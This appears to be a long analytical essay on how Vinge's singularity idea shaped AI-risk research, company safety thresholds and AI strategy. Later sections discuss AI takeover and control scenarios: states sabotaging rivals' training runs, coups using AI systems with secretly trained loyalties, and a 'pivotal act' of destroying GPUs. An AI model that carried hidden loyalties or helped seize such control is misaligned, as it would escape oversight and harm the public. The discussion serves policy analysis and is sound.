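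Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns competition, so thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If he wouldn't, something other than competition must explain his opposition.

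Some American politicians want the United States to stop without waiting for China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. On its own, this is the kind of law Vinge had in mind, because it would not bind anyone beyond the reach of American courts.

### What a delay is worth

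In November 2026, Vinge's passage reappeared in an argument that slowing AI development is hardly worthwhile. If AI would set off an intelligence explosion in four years at the present pace, halving the pace would only delay it to eight. The argument held that only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and that Vinge showed why competitors won't agree to one. Alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion started, so a few extra years beforehand would make little difference.

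The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that slowing down is not enough, but draws the opposite conclusion. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his comparison, Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but Häggström thought the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks.

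The same calculation for the proposed law gives 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The 12-to-18-month figure is probably too high, because a company could keep developing the next model with people and older AI systems during each wait.

Amodei's case for delay depends on how researchers would use the time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. Today's models have some of those abilities, and researchers can learn from their failures, so an extra year would be more useful now than it would have been then.

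Suppose superhuman AI built on the present schedule had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each extra year of research removed a quarter of the remaining risk. A two-year delay would cut the risk to about 11% without a permanent halt. If each year removed only 2% of the remaining risk, the same delay would leave it at about 19%. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Delay also has a downside, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

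The November argument also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of slowdown. Halving the general pace only postpones the start of an explosion, but a waiting period or a cap on computing power could slow the explosion itself, if people could still enforce it by then. Enforcement may be hard because the rules would have to apply to every company, and the AI systems themselves would have to obey them.

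Vinge thought human choices still mattered even if the Singularity was inevitable. In the same paper, he compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off. He wrote that people were free to "establish initial conditions" and make events less harmful, although it might not be clear which actions would do so.

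## How the singularity shaped the study of AI risk

People could have worried about AI without hearing of the singularity. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who didn't assume runaway progress, warned in *Science* that anyone who gives a task to a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they want. A modern worry that resembles something in Vinge's essay may therefore have come from elsewhere. People's own written accounts of what they read and what they did as a result are better evidence of influence.

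### From Vinge's stories to a mailing list

Vinge's fiction first influenced internet culture. In his novella *True Names* (1981), people move through a computer network under invented identities, among automated agents. Kevin Kelly wrote in Wired that many internet veterans credited the story with shaping their views on how to govern the internet, such as whether to tolerate anonymity. This influence concerned privacy rather than superhuman machines.

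The clearest link to AI risk is Yudkowsky, who described Vinge's influence on him in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998). In a collection of Vinge's stories, he found a sentence about history reaching a point where extrapolation breaks down. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Within months he had published "Staring into the Singularity", though by 1998 he thought large parts of it were wrong. He introduced another essay, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), as a series of guesses about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity".

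He posted the library story on the Extropians' mailing list. Their movement had begun in 1988 with *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More co-founded, and took its name from a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Extropians hoped that technology would give people longer lives, better minds and a future in space, and many of them were libertarians. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all argued on the list in the 1990s, years before they wrote their best-known work on AI.

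The Extropians had no shared view of the singularity. Max More was sceptical of it, and Robin Hanson questioned whether faster processors would bring faster progress. In the 1998 debate, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become far faster within a century without much effect on the rate of progress.

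The same debate contains an early version of the distinction between hard and soft takeoff, which AI risk researchers still use. Finney and colleagues record that Vinge divided the future "for planning purposes" into three cases: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He did not explain the last two terms, so his readers probably knew them already and he may not have coined them.

Yudkowsky was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He accepted that possibility and was not yet trying to prevent such a disaster. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes were anywhere between 0% and 90%.

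### From hastening the event to stopping it

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards AI more intelligent than humans, and only later realised that making such AI share humane values would be a problem.

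That history is slightly oversimplified. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts are compatible if the founders wanted to build the machine themselves as soon as possible and saw friendliness as one of its design requirements. They had noticed the safety problem early but did not yet think it was a reason to slow down.

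The institute's first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), fits this reading. Yudkowsky wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but in the table of contents he marked regulation and giving up the research with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus.

In late 2002, by his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky changed his mind about developing AI at full speed. He saw that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been disastrous if anyone had managed to build it. He had argued carefully for going ahead as fast as possible and for tolerating the risk of a basic mistake. He realised that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller, and that the only rule that would have saved him was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

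Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that solved safety first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both points are sound, and AI companies still have to choose between them. Researchers now usually follow Legg's approach and study safety on the systems they are building.

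MIRI has since moved further from its original aim. By 2020 its leaders were pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time. MIRI now calls for a complete stop to AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

### The Summits and DeepMind

From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. The investor Peter Thiel backed both, which made the conference attractive to people who wanted funding.

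One of them was Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who was starting DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the August 2010 Summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel. In his lecture, he argued that AI researchers should imitate the brain's software rather than its hardware, and gave the example of how the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. DeepMind's name first appeared in public in a corner of his opening slide.

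Hassabis got a brief chance to talk to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Business Insider reports that he talked about the difference between the bishop and the knight in chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

Keach Hagey credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel, according to a summary of *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI risk, also invested in DeepMind. He wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

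The idea of the singularity helped to launch a company that set out to build general AI. This is the idea's best-documented practical effect, and an awkward one for those who feared the singularity. It is harder to say how much difference the idea made. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman already had a company and a plan, and they might have found the money elsewhere. But few investors in 2010 took general AI seriously, and the Summit brought together some who did.

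### Dropping the word

At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. In *We are now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI (2013) also cited market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The institute's shift towards technical work was another reason. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of the announcement, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, approved of the change because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

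MIRI was also changing what it did, and described the change as a shift away from "movement-building". Its first research workshop, in November 2012, lasted eight days and had four participants. One was Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, who later argued for slow takeoff. The workshop was on logic, probability and reflection, the field that produced the work on how a machine could trust its successor.

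In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arguing among other things that a powerful AI might work like a map program, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. But he later helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

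### What the singularity added to Wiener's warning

Wiener's warning applies to any machine that is hard to interrupt. The idea of a singularity added a deadline, since people would have to solve alignment before machines began to improve themselves faster than people could follow. They might also have only one chance, because they could not correct a machine that had become much more capable than they were.

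In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky reached this view partly by way of engineering. Someone estimating the income from a toll bridge is being cautious if they assume half the expected traffic. The engineer is being cautious if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He argued that caution about AI works the same way:

| Question | Cautious forecaster assumes | Cautious designer assumes |
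|---|---|---|
| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| Who directs the improvements? | The AI needs human help | The AI directs them itself |
| How powerful is the AI? | It has to cooperate with people | It has technology that makes it far stronger than people |
| Can people fix mistakes? | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version must contain no fatal error |

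Yudkowsky added an argument based on the number of people at risk. An AI that ran a city's traffic might endanger a few million people, while a superintelligence could affect everyone. With six billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing them all has an expected toll of six million. By that arithmetic, a small chance of human extinction deserves about as much attention as the certain death of several million people, though he did not think arithmetic alone should decide the matter.

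The right-hand column is a sensible list of things to prepare for, but designers can prepare for something without expecting it to happen. Yudkowsky wanted designers to prepare for the fastest takeoff and also thought it the most likely. He recognized that caution can go too far, since designers can always make their assumptions so severe that the problem becomes impossible to solve. Preparing for the worst takeoff can also mean neglecting methods that would work in a milder one, such as releasing a weak system, watching it fail and correcting it.

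The strength of the one-chance argument depends on the speed of takeoff. If an AI becomes a thousand times as capable over a weekend, people have to trust a system a thousand times as capable as the last one they tested. If the same growth takes ten releases, each twice as capable as the last, the faults of each release are a much better guide to the faults of the next. A slow takeoff does not remove the problem entirely, because some release will still be the first whose failure people could not undo.

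This is why takeoff speed became a central variable in the field. The collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky includes chapters called "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", and Bostrom discussed takeoff speed at length in *Superintelligence*. Vinge's influence here is well documented, since both Yudkowsky and Bostrom had debated his concept of the singularity in 1998.

### What later researchers left behind

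Few researchers now give a window as firm as Vinge's 2005 to 2030. They usually give probabilities for a range of years, as Clark did in May 2026, and revise them. These forecasts are more honest about the uncertainty but harder to prove wrong. Someone who gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028 hasn't made a clear mistake if nothing happens by then.

Many researchers also stopped assuming that AI would transform the world in a single sudden event. Christiano expected a takeoff that would transform the economy over several years, and Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control without an AI takeover. If they are right, people will have more warning, but there may be no moment when everyone agrees that the danger has arrived.

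A third change made the subject respectable among machine learning researchers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed accidents that ordinary systems might cause. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its instructions did not mention vases, or might disable its vision so that it sees no mess. They argued that researchers could study such problems without invoking extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion less precise. Their paper shares a concern with the Singularity Institute's work but does not rely on any of its premises, so it supports Wiener's kind of worry at least as much as Vinge's.

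The word "singularity" has come back into use. In June 2026, Hassabis predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Clark quoted Vinge to the International Monetary Fund that October.

### Automated research as a warning line

Vinge's idea of a threshold survives most visibly in the safety frameworks of AI companies, which set out what a company will do if its models develop specific dangerous capabilities. Some of these thresholds concern weapons or hacking. Others concern AI that does AI research, and their inclusion alongside biological weapons suggests that the companies consider the feedback loop of AI improving AI dangerous.

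OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has two levels for "AI self-improvement":

- **High:** the model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had been given a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other would be an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace that lasts for several months.

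OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In Vinge's terms, the High level describes AI that amplifies people, while the Critical level describes AI that replaces them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025 also had two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level if AI progress became about twice as fast. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Doubling that pace would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year.

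Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company assesses whether AI could fully automate, or otherwise greatly accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress could upset the international balance of power. AI research is one of those fields. Anthropic also still assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of its own research.

None of these thresholds requires a runaway, since even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can double the pace of progress. The companies' thresholds would be crossed before Good's explosion, which is sensible because a warning that came only after the explosion had started would be of little use.

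A doubling is hard to check, however, because the result depends on the baseline. METR's baseline began in March 2024, while the March 2025 policy used 2018 to 2024. METR also used benchmark scores rather than effective compute. A company could therefore pass one test and fail the other, even if both were applied correctly.

Some of this influence can be traced. OpenAI's Critical level uses the phrase "recursively self improving", which came into the field from the people who argued about Good and Vinge. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, which was part of a research centre that Christiano had founded. But connections between colleagues do not prove that they passed on an idea. Even without Vinge's work, a company that lets its models write most of its code would have a practical reason to ask whether it can still check the work.

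### The charge of secular prophecy

Critics have long compared belief in the singularity to religion. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* says he is astonished by intelligent people who believe preposterous things. His examples are Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new bodies.

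Yudkowsky's 1998 message gives these critics good evidence. It refers to superhuman minds as "the Powers" and ends with a "Final Dawn". More importantly, it expresses a commitment that hardly changes when the chance of disaster goes from 0% to 90%, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by faith.

The comparison with religion does more to explain why the idea appeals to people than to show that it is false. Someone could believe for religious reasons that an asteroid is coming, and astronomers would still have to check. Yudkowsky also publicly gave up his faith that superhuman minds would be good, whereas prophets seldom renounce their beliefs in public. The criticism is strongest against confident claims that nobody could test, such as promises about what life after the singularity will be like.

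People on every side of the AI risk debate can now use religious language. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel said in a talk that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he used to fund.

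### Ideology and politics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of a technological utopia that descends from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the people who promise paradise from general AI and the people who fear extinction from it belong to the same tradition, and both encourage companies to build it.

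The history of the Extropians, the Singularity Institute and DeepMind shows that the movements overlap in people and money, but it is less clear that they share one ideology. MIRI wants to stop the research that DeepMind exists to do, and Hanson spent years arguing against Yudkowsky. The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, began as an Extropian, and both came to fear superhuman AI after decades of work on neural networks.

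Gebru and Torres's best argument is about testing, and it doesn't depend on intellectual ancestry. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no specific use to test it against. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with a limited, well-defined purpose, which many people who worry about extinction would welcome.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, treats superintelligence as a political idea in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for *Noema*. He argues that talk of its arrival makes one possible future look inevitable and gives authority to the few companies and experts who claim they can manage it. In his view, this makes questions about who should own these systems, and whether to build them at all, look technical.

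The history partly supports him. People who expected the singularity often concluded that they had better build it first, and companies that warn about their products are also advertising how powerful those products are. A warning can be both convenient and correct, but a better reply to him is to look at what the warning leads people to ask for. Amodei has proposed letting regulators block the training of some models, which could cost Anthropic a great deal, though strict rules can also protect a leading company from smaller competitors. A demand for a complete halt, like MIRI's, is hard to explain as a way of selling AI.

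### Whether present harms lost out

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complains that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI does now, such as surveillance and the concentration of power. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) develops her complaint into a ranking of risks, with lost jobs, bias and concentrated power among the observable ones, and recursive self-improvement and misaligned superintelligence among the speculative ones. He thinks that focusing on speculative risks diverts money, lets large companies pose as the only competent guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse.

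His evidence that the speculative risks are remote is weak. To show that progress has not accelerated, he draws a line of improving performance from 2012 to 2025, but he calculated it from the growth of computing power and a known formula for how performance depends on computing power, so it could not have shown an acceleration from any other cause. He also points out that yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But a model that already gets about 90% of the answers right cannot gain another 16 points.

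His account is also partly out of date. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, but a year later METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely with AI's help. He was still right that people choose the goals and run the research.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the separate claim about attention in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

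The experiments answer the complaint as it applies to public worry, but not as it applies to budgets and parliamentary time, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. A foundation that gives $14.7 million to MIRI can't give the same money to people studying biased hiring software. But supporters of the two causes often want the same things from government, including outside inspection of AI companies and limits on how much power a few of them can hold.

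## How the singleton shaped AI strategy

Strategies for advanced AI differ most on whether any single actor should gain decisive control. Some people want to prevent this. Others expect somebody to gain control and want it to be a careful developer or a democratic government. Others would share control among many owners or countries, or stop the research before anyone gains it.

### The OpenAI founders' quarrel

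OpenAI's founders began with a premise much like Vinge's. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, and Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was causing him extreme stress, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

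OpenAI started as a nonprofit, but by 2017 its founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power and began to negotiate over creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or 16 if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

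A week later two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They argued that since Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He resigned as co-chair the following February.

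OpenAI (2024) published these emails, with parts blacked out, while Musk was suing the company. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same message, so its wording isn't in doubt, but OpenAI chose which emails to publish.

Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman refused to rely on that, because they were worried about what he would be able to do. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage also depends on ability, since it covers an advantage that the holder never uses.

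Their solution was less convincing than their objection. Two months earlier Sutskever had proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", so the founders meant to prevent a dictatorship by getting far ahead themselves. Dividing power among a board of 16 inside the leading company protects its founders from one another, but it does much less for everyone outside, because those 16 people would still decide the fate of the world.

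### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would have the great powers hold one another back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the observation that it is much easier to wreck an AI project than to protect one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works like this:

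1. A state begins a project that could give it a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether the project goes well or badly. If the state controls its AI, they are at its mercy, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone.
3. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project.
4. The state foresees this and doesn't try.

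The rivals can escalate their attacks in stages. They might begin by spying, then secretly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. They could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres by burying them, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could sabotage the site before it was complete.

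Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists but needs maintenance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept both vulnerable and gave each a reason not to attack. Similarly, states could agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also build the centres far from cities, make clear which actions would provoke which response, and admit inspectors. To protect a company's secrets, an AI inspector might read the company's code on site and report only whether it was building a forbidden model.

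The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a training run will produce. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that a single alarmed rival is enough for an attack, so whether one happens depends on the most nervous state. Suppose five states watch a harmless project and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them will attack.

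Inspections would reduce such mistakes, and the escalation ladder would limit the harm from some of them, since a spoiled training run costs money but kills nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the lower rungs may stop working. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that level of security is implausible, partly because it would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They want companies to protect their models against terrorists, but not to attempt protection against a superpower. The plan therefore works only if AI companies can keep out a well-funded terrorist group but not Chinese or American intelligence. No one has shown that companies could stay within that range for long, especially once AI systems are finding and fixing security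 holes.

The standoff isn't meant to last forever. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that once trust had improved, the powers could jointly supervise a slow process in which AI develops better AI, eventually reaching superintelligence. They call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", but this ending might not be multipolar. If the great powers jointly controlled the only superintelligence and used it to prevent anyone from building another, they would be close to the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

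### Coups without soldiers

Deterrence between states does not protect against a president or chief executive who uses AI to take over their own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this danger in an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. AI that could keep a regime in power without human soldiers and officials could also help someone seize power.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others then use throughout the government and the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

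To guard against these dangers, developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and outside experts would examine the systems for hidden loyalties. Courts, legislatures and other parts of government would also have access to capable AI, so that no small group had a monopoly on it.

Each safeguard has a weak point. Nobody yet has a reliable test for a hidden loyalty, and giving more people access to powerful AI also lets more people misuse it. The most basic difficulty is that the safeguards only work if the leaders they would restrain cooperate. They are easiest to adopt early, while each leader still has reason to fear that somebody else will seize power.

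Anthropic has adopted a version of the first safeguard. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to think and behave. One of the constitution's absolute rules is that Claude must never help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Such seizures have always needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, even if the order comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

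A machine that judges the legitimacy of its orders could itself be dangerous, because it might wrongly decide that a lawful government had become a tyranny. Anthropic therefore lets Claude refuse to take part but not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. This makes a mistaken refusal fairly harmless, but it also limits the protection, because anyone who can retrain Claude could remove the prohibition or use a different model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The prohibition would therefore work best against a customer, an official or an employee who can give Claude orders but can't change its training.

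### One protective act

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI reasoned that even if one careful team learned how to build a safe superhuman AI, a careless team might build a deadly one a few months later. The careful team would therefore have to use its AI to prevent this. The MIRI researchers called such a step a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky's usual example is using the AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, though he offers it only to illustrate the scale required, not as a plan.

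A single act appeals to those who doubt that people can teach a machine all of human morality. The AI would only need to do one limited job safely and then stop. Its makers would not have to rule the world or decide what kind of future everyone should have.

A single act would probably not be enough, though. Governments and companies would build new chips, so destroying the old ones would gain only the time the factories needed to recover. To gain more, somebody would have to keep destroying chips or stand ready to do so. An agency that could keep doing this against the will of every government would have at least the first of the singleton's two powers, the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy.

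In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out, because a laboratory that intends to impose its will on the world gives every other laboratory and government a reason to distrust it and race against it. He preferred that many institutions make the world safe together. Defenders can answer that institutions are slow and a careless rival might not wait for them. But the plan also requires an AI already aligned well enough to be trusted with enormous power. MIRI no longer expects anyone to build one in time, which is one reason it now asks governments for a halt.

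### An American lead

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of months in AI could be decisive and that a government should hold it. He predicted that the American government would take charge of the leading AI project before the end of the decade. He wanted the project to work closely with allied democracies and guard its secrets far better than companies do.

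Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would make the project safer as well as stronger, because a country two years ahead could stop to investigate a worrying result, while a country only two months ahead could not. The United States could then offer other countries a share of the benefits and promise not to attack them, and in exchange they would give up their own attempts at superintelligence. He compared this offer with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

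If other countries accepted, they would keep their governments and grow richer. But one alliance would have the only superintelligence, and everyone else would have to trust it to keep its promise. The result would be a singleton only if the alliance could enforce the bargain against a country that later backed out.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the plan would fail much earlier, because China would not wait for it to succeed. A giant computing site in the American desert would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to attack, and a large share of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that such a project would most likely end in extreme escalation and, at worst, kill everyone.

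Aschenbrenner replies that China will race no matter what the United States does, so American restraint would only hand over the lead. This reply would be strong if China already had an all-out national project, but it is weaker if Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, as ChinaTalk argues, because an American sprint would then speed up their progress too.

### Stepping aside for a rival

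OpenAI once promised to drop out of a close race to build AGI. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI's charter, published that year, committed it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

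The promise might help because teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues neglect safety only to beat one another. A team without rivals has no reason to neglect it. But the promise conflicts with the founders' fear of an AGI dictatorship, because a merger of the two best projects removes one of the few outsiders who could keep the leader in check. The charter tries to address this by requiring that the other project share OpenAI's values.

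OpenAI itself would have judged whether a competitor was trustworthy and how likely it was to win. A company that has spent billions of dollars trying to win will seldom conclude that a competitor is both trustworthy and about to succeed. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so no outsider could have shown that OpenAI had broken the promise.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped the commitment from its new statement of principles, although the charter was still on its website in June. The timing is awkward because, a month after the report, Jack Clark of OpenAI's rival Anthropic forecast that AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is close to the situation the clause described, though the achievement is slightly different and the period slightly longer.

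Altman still says he opposes sole control. He wrote that April that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring". But sharing a product with customers is different from sharing control over it, because a handful of people can still decide what the model will refuse to do and who gets the next one.

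### One project for many countries

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AI project could become a singleton without anyone planning it. The project's governing board decides whose instructions the AI will follow, and the natural choice is the board itself. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board controls a superintelligence that nobody else can match. The board then decides what happens to the world, even if it decides to give its power away.

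Forethought doesn't claim that this is the likeliest outcome, and describes the note as work in progress. It asks what kind of project would be best if the outcome were possible. Its answer is a project run by several democratic governments, with these rules:

- **A time limit.** The members agree to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, because they will understand the problem better by then and will have AI to advise them.
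- **Fixed votes.** Each country's share of the votes stays the same however fast its population grows. Otherwise a country could take over by creating vast numbers of digital citizens.
- **Weighted votes.** If every country had one vote, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.
- **Benefits for outsiders.** Countries outside the project get large benefits and credible promises that members will respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the technology or attack the data centres.

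Most of humanity would have no vote in such a coalition. Forethought answers this objection by arguing that the United States would never agree to a global democracy, so insisting on one could lead it to go ahead alone. Forethought also argues that a coalition achieves most of the gain in representation, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

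The practical part of this answer is stronger than the arithmetic, which would make adding nine people to a dictator's inner circle worth as much as extending the vote from 800 million people to eight billion. Forethought's survey evidence is more relevant. Of the people surveyed in 24 countries, 64% approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. But people who approve of strong leaders may not want one to control a superintelligence.

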